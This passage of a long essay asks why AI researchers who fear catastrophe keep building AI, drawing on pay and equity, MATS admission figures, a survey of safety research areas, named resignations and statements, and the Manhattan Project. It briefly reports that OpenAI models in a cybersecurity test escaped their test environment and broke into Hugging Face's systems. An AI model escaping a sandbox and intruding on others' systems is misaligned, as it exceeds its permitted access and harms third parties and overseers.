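The question is much harder for a researcher with a large shareholding. In the earlier example, a selfish researcher who put the risk at 10% supported a halt that would cut it in half, even though she would lose $1 million in shares. If she instead had an average Anthropic holding and the halt made it worthless, she would lose $44 million. She would then oppose the halt even if she were certain of catastrophe without it, because halving that risk would be worth only $25 million to her if she valued her life the same as before. This calculation overstates the effect, because people put a higher value on their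 lives as they get richer, and a halt might not make the shares worthless. Still, a large holding could make a researcher's estimate of the risk almost irrelevant to the policy she wants.

### Computing power, papers and expertise

Leaving a frontier company also means losing access to its computers and unreleased models. MATS, a fellowship that trains newcomers in safety research, gives each of its autumn 2026 fellows $8,000 a month for computing. That is enough for many experiments on small models but not for training anything close to the frontier. Researchers who move to safety work within the company keep more of their access, although safety work seems to get only a small share of Anthropic's computing power.

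Researchers who switch to safety may find it easier to publish. Frontier companies keep much of their capabilities research private, while OpenAI lists publishable research among the duties of its alignment oversight job. Newcomers can publish too, and MATS, a training program for safety researchers, says its participants have coauthored more than 150 papers, with over 7,800 citations.

The cost in lost expertise depends on what a person does now. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS scored applicants for experimental work with a formula:

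score = 0.50 × R + 0.35 × T + 0.15 × S

R stands for research skills, T for technical execution and S for soft skills. MATS multiplied R by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in a field adjacent to the proposed work, and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. An applicant from a distant field with otherwise perfect marks would therefore score 80 out of 100. The Bayesian programmer may be in roughly this position, well behind an equally gifted applicant with the right background. The pretraining researcher would have an easier time, since OpenAI wants its alignment researchers to have trained, evaluated or debugged large models.

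Visas are a problem for foreign researchers who change employers, whether or not they work on safety. Anthropic warns that it can't sponsor visas for every role or candidate, and it gives the same warning for alignment science and pretraining roles. A researcher who transfers within a company keeps the same sponsor, but one who leaves for a small nonprofit needs a new sponsor.

The risk to a researcher's standing among colleagues probably falls mainly on academics, as the interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger suggested.

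### Competition for safety jobs

A researcher who accepts these costs still has to find a job, and even temporary training places are hard to get. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 804 reached the stage at which mentors review applications. Mentors ranked 189 of them as possible choices, and 126 got offers, or 5.7% of all applicants. The offer rate was 6.4% for experimental research and 5.2% for theory. In summer 2022, when MATS first took open applications, it accepted 33%, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

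The other 63 people whom mentors ranked went on a waiting list. Each summer fellow received $15,000 for living expenses and $12,000 for computing, so taking all 63 would have cost about $1.7 million, plus housing and office space. MATS also turned away most people who applied to be mentors for its winter 2026 programme, so the small number of places isn't simply due to a shortage of willing mentors.

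Some of the rejected applicants might have done well. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. MATS could test this only on people it had admitted, who already resembled one another, so its selection process may be better at weeding out weak applicants than these figures suggest.

Permanent jobs are also scarce. At the growth rate McAleese estimated, the field would add about 130 technical jobs in 2026, or about 250 if it is twice as large as his figure. More than 2,000 people are expected to graduate from fellowships, far more than the number of new jobs, though people leaving their jobs also create vacancies.

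Despite this competition, MATS describes the field as "talent-constrained". Both can be true if employers have plenty of beginners but too few experienced people. METR, for instance, wants managers who can judge research on many different problems and notice early when a project is going wrong. The advertised salary goes up to $450,000, and METR says it might pay exceptional researchers much more. At MATS, most fellows who go on to safety jobs are "Iterators", who develop existing ideas through experiments. The share of "Connectors", who come up with new lines of research, seems to have fallen, though their number has generally grown with the programme.

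The pretraining researcher has the kind of experience that beginners lack, so the low acceptance rate at MATS says little about her own chances.

### Turned away, or never applied

Many people try to enter the field and fail. In MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, said they had applied before. Completed applications rose from 878 for the seventh programme to 2,210 for the tenth, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* These people don't work on safety partly because there are too few places.

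Most worried researchers probably never apply. Even if every MATS applicant were one of the roughly 7,000 worried conference authors estimated earlier, more than two-thirds of those authors would not have applied, and many applicants are in fact new to research. An established professor would be more likely to start a safety project or apply for a job directly, but few established professionals responded to Arkose's emails, and none of the interested researchers who answered Gates's follow-up had done anything new.

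Some experienced researchers may not apply for places in safety work because they expect to be rejected. That would also result from the shortage of places, although it would look like a lack of interest. Funders could test this by paying for more places and checking whether the number of experienced applicants rises, or whether the same pool of newcomers applies and more of them get in.

Contacts may matter as much as available places. In MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, 123 former fellows most often credited the programme with connections and a stronger résumé, rather than new skills. The survey was voluntary, so it favours people for whom things went well. Still, it suggests that some capable researchers are outside the field because nobody in it knows them.

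### What safety experts think is achievable

Machine learning researchers in general tend to see alignment as hard and no more valuable to work on today than other problems, but safety specialists are more optimistic, at least about parts of the subject. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them, starting with people who had written important papers in each area. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025, about half of whom worked at universities.

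Participants chose areas they knew and rated two statements about each, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement about importance was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion of damage. The statement about tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. They dropped 29 areas with too few ratings and ranked the other 76.

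| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting the abilities that emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 74 | Why very large networks can still generalise well | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
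| 75 | Hidden biases of training algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | The mathematical landscape that training searches | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The areas at the bottom of this survey belong to the general theory of deep learning, which gives some support to a theorist who concludes that her expertise can't do much for safety.

The exact ranks are unreliable because only three or four people rated the top-ranked area. The best-supported result is for finding harmful abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured. Sixteen people rated this area, with unusually little disagreement, and gave it 4.38 for importance and 4.25 for tractability.

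These ratings are hard to reconcile with the idea that extra effort is pointless. $5 million a year pays for about a dozen researchers at the middle of METR's salary range, before computing and other costs. So the participants thought a team of this size could make measurable progress in two years. If they are right, a single capable researcher could make a noticeable difference in one of these areas.

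All but one of the 53 participants in O'Brien and colleagues' survey considered at least one area of safety work both important and tractable. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the survey mostly invited people who had chosen to work in these areas and asked them to rate their own specialities. Few researchers who think safety work is hopeless would have been invited. The survey also defined severe harm as 100 deaths, so an area could score well without doing anything to prevent extinction.

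### The case that more researchers would achieve little

Survey participants were optimistic mainly about measuring danger. They gave three kinds of tests for specific dangers an average tractability rating of 4.3. Five approaches to supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check averaged 3.3 for tractability, only slightly above neutral. One of these, iterated distillation and amplification, uses weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones in a series of steps. It scored 4.00 for importance and 3.22 for tractability.

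A pessimist can therefore accept the survey's results and still think researchers can't solve the central problem. A test may show that a model deceives its users, but that helps only if someone knows how to fix the model or is willing not to release it. The specialists also have no agreed plan for making AI safe once it surpasses people. They disagreed most about designing systems that engineers can prove are safe. Twelve people rated the tractability of this work on a five-point scale, and their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.7, so some were very hopeful and others thought the money would achieve little.

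A problem with a low tractability score may still be solvable, because the survey asked only about what $10 million and two years could achieve. Preventing a model from copying itself to outside computers scored 2.75 for tractability and 4.00 for importance. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that such problems may need longer and larger programmes. That would be a reason for more people to work on them together, but little encouragement to a researcher thinking of switching alone.

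Safety work can also speed up the technology it is meant to control. One participant worried that this effect might cancel out the benefits of the top-ranked area, because learning to predict new abilities could help companies produce them. OpenAI's Pretraining Safety team aims to build "safer, more capable base models". A researcher who moved there from ordinary pretraining might still be making models more capable.

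### Why a neglected problem might repay effort

Many people who recommend safety research reply that so few researchers work on it that each new one counts for more. Suppose that progress grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, so that every doubling of a field adds the same amount. One more person in a field of N then adds an amount roughly proportional to 1/N. Using the earlier rough estimate of 600 safety researchers and 2,750 people training frontier models, one more person adds about 4.6 times as much to safety as to capabilities, or 2.3 times as much if there are 1,200 safety researchers.

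On these assumptions, the pretraining researcher's safety work would do more good than harm even if it sped up capabilities as much as her old job did. But this assumes that a 1% gain in safety research does as much good as a 1% gain in capabilities does harm. If it does only a tenth as much good, her safety work would do more harm than good if it sped up capabilities that much. Progress may also not follow a logarithmic curve. If alignment depends on an insight that nobody is close to finding, 600 more researchers could fail to find it, just as the first 600 did.

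Switching also helps less if someone else would have done the same work. When a beginner takes one of the 126 places at MATS, someone on the waiting list misses out, so the field gains only the difference between what the two would contribute. An experienced researcher adds more if the job would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone much weaker. The people most likely to help are therefore also the ones who earn the most in their current jobs.

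### Too hard, or too costly

A researcher who says that safety work is hopeless may sincerely believe it, or may find it a convenient reason to keep a well-paid job. Changes in pay and in research prospects should affect these two kinds of researchers differently.

| What changes | If the work seems too hard | If the move costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Safety jobs match current pay and shares | Few people move | Many people move |
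| Researchers find a method that clearly works | Many people move | Few people move at lower pay |
| Employees can sell their shares | Little changes | More people leave for safety nonprofits |

The companies could use their existing records to test whether money is the main obstacle to switching. OpenAI advertises the same salaries for reasoning and misalignment research but higher ones for pretraining data. If money matters most, people on the reasoning team should ask to transfer to safety more often than people who prepare data. Requests would be better evidence than completed transfers, because a safety team may have no vacancy. If hardly anyone on either team asks, money isn't the main obstacle. That wouldn't show that they think safety work is hopeless, since they might enjoy their current work more or see little risk.

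People who already believe in safety work tend to stay with it. In a 2024 survey of 72 MATS alumni, 78% were working on alignment or control, and only one was working on capabilities. These alumni had chosen to train for safety research, and fewer than half of those invited replied, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary engineer would do. But it suggests that the prospect of better pay in capabilities research doesn't quickly draw away everyone with the right skills.

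The third test has begun. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had already sold $14 billion of shares by June 2026. Anthropic's stock market listing lets its employees cash in much larger holdings once they are allowed to sell. If many then leave for nonprofits or universities, money was probably holding them back. If they stay, they may still be waiting for more shares to vest, but those who already have enough money for a lifetime will find it harder to say they couldn't afford to leave.

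## What people inside the AI companies say and do

A few employees of frontier companies have resigned over the risk from AI and publicly explained why. Many more have said they share the fear but have kept their jobs. Some who left and some who stayed give similar estimates of the risk. The large surveys reach few people in either group.

### Warnings and departures before July 2026

The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, Time reported. They called for reducing the risk to be a global priority, but didn't say who should do it or promise to build anything more slowly. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, also signed. He had left Google that month to speak freely. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton put the chance of catastrophe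 at 10% to 20%.

In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a "Superalignment" team, which was to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. The Next Web recounts that the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Although Leike left over OpenAI's handling of the risk, he moved to Anthropic, which builds the same technology, and still works there.

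Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached AGI. He later told *The New York Times* that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI withdrew the threat and he kept his shares. He could have left and kept them by signing, so he risked the money to be free to criticise OpenAI rather than to leave it.

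In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter complaining that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", as quoted in The Hill. Six of the thirteen withheld their names.

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril", and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and published an essay in *The New York Times* comparing the company's mistakes with Facebook's. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* covers her essay as part of a wider worry about AI products designed to hold people's attention. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned on "principle" over a deal with the US Department of Defense, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

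Hitzig and Kalinowski were not objecting to a risk of extinction, although news reports tend to group exits like theirs as safety resignations. Their departures still show that well-paid staff at these companies will sometimes leave for reasons of conscience, which makes it harder to argue that money always keeps people in their jobs.

### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On July 28, employees of several frontier companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. A copy of the list made that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). A week later the total was above 1,300 (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). The signers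 included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted governments to be able to slow development, but took no position on when to do so. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they did not call for a stop or a pause.

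Nate Soares, the speaker at the Harvard event, called the statement soft-pedalling. The signers wrote that a good future with AI is "not guaranteed". Soares replied that if engineers disagreed about a bridge as widely as experts disagree about AI, the authorities would close the bridge. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on the blog thezvi, defends the mild wording because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the risk is.

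The statement is so mild that a signature is poor evidence of what someone believes. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed it, wrote that the world is in a "deadly race" and must slow down together to survive. Gao's colleague Dean Ball, who also signed, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one.

Andrew Trask used staff numbers from LinkedIn to calculate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of July 28, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. Those staff numbers include people who do no research. If a quarter of employees train models or do the research behind them, and every signature came from that group, about 39% of the group at Anthropic and 13% at OpenAI would have signed. The true shares must be lower, because recruiters and salespeople also signed.

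Some signers do the kind of work that prompts the charge of contradiction. At least five signers at OpenAI included pretraining in their job titles. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, said "I used to wish it was easier to find big training wins" and that he now half wishes it were harder. These people want a way for everyone to slow down and keep working in the meantime, which is close to what the inevitability explanation predicts.

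Their employers also kept building AI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the statement and, on August 28, began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. General fear about AI had not interrupted the work, but OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training, at least briefly, while they investigated what their models had done in cybersecurity tests.

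### Jacob Coxon resigns

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on pretraining for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, also signed Pacing the Frontier. Six weeks later, on September 8, he announced on X that he had resigned. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said staff at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understood the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

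Coxon went further than the July statement, suggesting that the world might need a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He also asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions.

According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Coxon said that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that shares there begin to vest after six. He therefore left with no Anthropic shares, though he kept those he had earned at OpenAI. If financial incentives determined when people leave, they would tend to leave soon after a vesting date, as Axios presumes earlier leavers from other companies did. Coxon left two months before one. His OpenAI shares made this easier to afford, and leaving early made him more believable because, as he told Axios, he no longer had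 anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals. He objected to what a race would force it to do later, such as skipping steps in overseeing its models. He thought his colleagues' fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped them justify pressing ahead.

Critics focused on how briefly Coxon had worked at Anthropic. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that anyone could reach so definite a conclusion "after six weeks on the job". A short stay is a good reason to doubt a newcomer's account of how Anthropic makes decisions, but a weaker reason to doubt Coxon's report of what AI researchers say in private. That report draws on three years at two companies, and several of his colleagues confirmed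 it within a day.

Another objection is that Coxon could have done more good by staying. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) grants that the resignation got attention, but says it would have been better if he had raised his concerns from within. That advice better suits a safety researcher or an executive. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, and after four months he can't have had much say over when Anthropic released them.

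Almost all the effect of his leaving came from the publicity, because Anthropic can hire another pretraining researcher. But another researcher who resigns with the same message can't count on that much publicity and might reach very few people. His first post had 169 million views within a week, while Leike's in 2024 reached about 6 million and Sharma's about 1 million. Lichtenberg attributes some of the difference to timing, since Americans had turned against data centres during 2026, and some to luck.

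### The people who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon within hours. He agreed with Coxon, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, which was the closest he came in the post to giving a reason for staying.

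Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He gave commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors as reasons why companies keep building AI. Neither is a reason for a particular person to work at an AI company, though someone who trusts Anthropic more than its rivals could easily adopt the second.

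Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar posts. Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI had no settled probability for literal extinction, but thought that at the current pace humanity would need luck to avoid all the bad outcomes. Drake Thomas of Anthropic said he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% higher chance of survival, and expected that many colleagues would too. The article asked whether they would really do so once Anthropic's shares were on the market.

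Thomas could be sincere and still never give up any money. Suppose he owns the average Anthropic holding of about $44 million and would pay all of it to improve the odds by one percentage point. Quitting would achieve much less. In the earlier illustration, a researcher who quit reduced the risk by one in a million, which is 10,000 times smaller. At the same rate, he would pay $4,400 for that, far less than resigning would cost him. He might well value the larger improvement at more than his whole holding, but he would have to value it at hundreds of times more before quitting an ordinary well-paid job made sense on these figures.

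Amodei gave the fullest defence of staying. On September 12 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more" than he disagreed with him. He wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer. He argued that if careful companies refused to build AI, the world would either lose these benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments.

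He also explained that he saw little point in a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The only step he committed Anthropic to taking on its own was to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. This is a real concession, though it doesn't by itself slow development.

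### Similar fears, different choices

| Person | Work | Stated risk | Choice | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI research at Google | 10–20% chance of catastrophe | Left | To speak freely |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance at OpenAI | 70% chance of ruin or catastrophic harm | Left | Lost confidence in the company |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining at Anthropic | Could kill everyone this decade | Left | Neither company he worked for acts responsibly |
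| Evan Hubinger | Alignment at Anthropic | Over 10% chance of extinction within a decade | Stayed | Believes the company is trying its best |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" | Stayed | Benefits of AI, and fear of who else would build it |

The risk estimates in the table cover different outcomes, so they are only roughly comparable. Even so, they are a poor guide to who left and who stayed. For example, Amodei's figure is higher than Hinton's. Kokotajlo's is much higher than anyone else's in the table, which fits the idea that people leave when they are afraid enough, but he is only one person.

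Kokotajlo, Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei all say the risk is serious. They differ more in how much they trust the AI companies they have worked for. Kokotajlo and Coxon had concluded that their employers would not act responsibly, while Hubinger and Amodei think that Anthropic, for all its faults, improves the odds. They disagree, then, about whether working at a frontier company adds to the risk. The blogger paddo is less kind in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), arguing that Amodei accepted Coxon's diagnosis because the real dispute is about "who gets to hold the wheel".

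The kind of work people do also matters, though less than one might expect. Hubinger's job is to reduce the danger, so he can stay without contradicting himself, a defence Coxon didn't have. But Leike, Sharma and Alex Turner also worked on safety, and all three left. Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026 and later wrote that Coxon was right. The OpenAI pretraining staff who signed in July are the closest match to Coxon, because they did the same kind of work and endorsed the same statement, but they stayed. Their signatures don't explain why. They may hope for AI's benefits, trust OpenAI more than he did, or have more unvested shares.

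It is hard to know whether trust in an employer leads people to stay or results from staying, since someone who has decided to keep a job has good reason to think well of the company. Coxon's remark about paranoia is useful because he had heard the argument about rivals from inside the company and found it exaggerated. But he had just quit, and people who quit have a reason to think badly of the company they left.

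### Warnings as marketing

Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. According to Axios, many people took it for either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". Warning that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, which appeals to investors. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) also noticed that the subject had returned to the news just as AI companies were preparing to list their shares.

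This reading only partly fits what each person stood to gain. Coxon had no Anthropic shares. His OpenAI shares might gain from talk of powerful AI, but they would probably lose a great deal from the temporary ban he suggested. Hubinger had more to gain from a successful listing, and his own field looks more important when people are frightened. Yet he told prospective investors that his company has no plan for controlling what it is trying to build, which was unlikely to raise its price. Anthropic officially replied to the resignation with conventional reassurance about "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry".

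Sceptics also found signs of planning. According to paddo, *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. Coxon had evidently briefed the newspaper in advance, as people who resign to make a point often do. This shows that he wanted attention, which he never hid.

The claim that warnings about AI risk are marketing is most persuasive in Amodei's case. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. The leading company loses least if everyone slows down together. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf concludes that the industry shouldn't be left to regulate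 itself, which follows whether or not Amodei is sincere.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk also responded favourably to the proposal, although Karpf thinks Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI. A desire to protect a lead explains their support less well than Anthropic's. A better test of that motive would be whether Anthropic still wants limits on the pace of AI development after a rival overtakes it.

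Marketing also can't explain why the fear existed before the products did, or why academics with nothing to sell give similar estimates of the risk. It could still affect how often companies mention the fear and which remedies they recommend. Someone who is sincerely afraid but owns shares in an AI company will find it easier to propose a slowdown that keeps the shares valuable than one that doesn't.

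### A belief that colleagues share

Insiders might also be sincere but mistaken, because they spend their days with people who think alike. The common sentiment Wang reports among peers could have arisen because each of them weighed the evidence separately or because they absorbed the view from one another. Anthropic's staff were three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign Pacing the Frontier, for reasons that are equally unclear. Anthropic asks applicants about safety, so it may hire more people who already worry about it. Its staff may also influence one another, or may have found it easy to sign something their chief executive had signed.

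The burst of agreement in September has two possible explanations. In a preference cascade, people who have kept an opinion to themselves admit it once others do. In what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, people come to believe something because they keep hearing it. Lichtenberg thinks an availability cascade better explains the public reaction, and stresses that it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The preference cascade fits the insiders better. Hubinger and Coxon had both signed in July, and Amodei had given his 25% estimate a year earlier, so their fear can't have come from a viral post.

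An older group culture could still have given the insiders the same fear years ago. Outsiders' views offer some check on that fear. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall), Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits described the recent break-ins as mainly "security incidents" and thought better security practice might be the more attainable place to start. He declined to predict the future, and agreed that alignment looks harder than his own field. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was more worried about what thousands of agents could do together. Benthall complains that the insiders never specify the hazard, and wonders which outcomes could be "similarly bad" to extinction.

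These critics may be right that the insiders overestimate the danger, but the gap between belief and behaviour would remain, because it depends on what the researchers believe. If a shared culture has distorted their views, it is more likely to have distorted their excuse for staying than their estimate of the risk. A fear of AI is uncomfortable for people who build it, so they have little motive to adopt it. The belief that every rival is more reckless gives them a reason to stay, so they all have a motive to hold it.

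### The people nobody hears from

The well-known researchers who quit AI companies over safety are a poor guide to their former colleagues. Suppose 1,000 researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, twenty of them quit because of it, and five of the twenty explain why in public. Newspaper readers would hear about those five, but not about the 980 who saw the same risk and stayed. The real proportions are unknown, but public departures are certainly rare. By Trask's figures, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division employ about 26,000 people, so even fifty resignations over safety would be about 0.2% of their staff.

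Some people also leave without any public announcement. Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, did so less than a year after joining, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. Her reasons may have had nothing to do with catastrophe. But if some people who leave quietly are frightened, counting only those who speak out understates how often fear changes what people do. Agreements like the one Kokotajlo refused to sign would have added to this undercount by keeping critics silent after they left.

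The people who stay and speak up are also unusual. Several of Coxon's supporters work on safety, so worrying about AI is part of their job, and they can explain why they work at the company more easily than a pretraining researcher can. Zeteo chose its nine experts because they had warned about AI. An engineer who thought the subject was silly had little reason to join the argument and risked looking callous if he did.

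Roughly 96% of the staff in Trask's count had not signed Pacing the Frontier by the end of its first day. Some had probably not seen it. Others may doubt the risk, dislike the remedy, fear for their careers, or think statements achieve nothing. If most of those who didn't sign think the risk is negligible, few people at these companies are acting against their beliefs, and Hubinger and Coxon come from a worried minority. But if most of them privately agree with Coxon, the contribution gap is far larger than the public cases suggest.

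A confidential survey of everyone who does research at a frontier company could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would estimate the risk, describe what they work on, and say whether they think their own work raises or lowers the risk. They would answer the same questions again when they leave. An outside organisation would have to run the survey and keep the employer from seeing the answers, because researchers whose shares haven't vested have the most to lose by answering honestly.

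## Why most Manhattan Project scientists stayed

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that made the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the best-documented case of scientists who feared what they were building. Many of its physicists joined because they thought Nazi Germany might get the bomb first. By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but nearly all the physicists stayed. Their letters, petitions, memoirs and the results of a secret ballot are now public, so historians know far more about their private opinions than about those of researchers inside the frontier AI companies.

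### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist from Warsaw, realised in February 1939 that splitting uranium atoms could set off an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled trying to forget the idea because he thought scientists should not make weapons of mass destruction. But he feared that German physicists would be less scrupulous, and when Germany overran Poland that September he decided to work on a bomb. He hoped nobody would ever use it, and reasoned that if Hitler's enemies had the bomb too, they could deter him by threatening to retaliate.

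Rotblat began experiments in Liverpool and in early 1944 moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. There he saw how much money and labour the bomb took, even in a country whose factories the war had not damaged, and began to doubt that Germany could build one. He stayed in case German scientists had found a shortcut. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, told him in October that Germany was not working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

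*Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", describes two earlier shocks. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. The physicist Niels Bohr also warned Rotblat that the bomb would lead to an arms race between East and West. But Rotblat told a writer for The New York Review of Books that he left because of the news about Germany. The dates are consistent with this, since he had stayed for about eight months after Groves's remark.

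Leaving was unpleasant for Rotblat. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick file of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the file contained fabrications, and the chief conceded that it was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

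The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks the usual account of Rotblat's exit is too simple. In *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) summarises the argument of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British also pushed him out. They had quarrelled with Groves over French scientists who wanted to go home to Paris, and Chadwick could ease the dispute by removing everyone who wasn't British from his team, including Rotblat, who had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Brown adds that for some years after the war Rotblat taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme. Rotblat warned readers in 1985 that he had left out personal matters, which were not unimportant. If Brown is right, even the most famous resignation on principle had other causes, and a modern resignation letter may also leave some out.

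Lise Meitner, who helped discover nuclear fission, never joined the Manhattan Project. She had fled Nazi Germany in 1938 and had as much reason to fear a German bomb as anyone. In 1943 she was invited to work at Los Alamos with her nephew Otto Frisch and other scientists from Britain. She replied, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" (quoted from Ruth Sime's biography in Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes*).

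Meitner refused to work on the bomb while the German threat still looked real, and Rotblat left the project only when that threat had gone. He was willing to build a terrible weapon if someone worse might otherwise get it first, so new facts could change his mind. As she stated it, her refusal didn't depend on who else might get the bomb, and it made sense even if it would do nothing to delay the work.

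### The race ended and the work sped up

Rotblat could no longer discuss the subject with colleagues once he had said he was leaving, but he had some idea of why they stayed from earlier conversations and much later ones. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off the debate until peacetime. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

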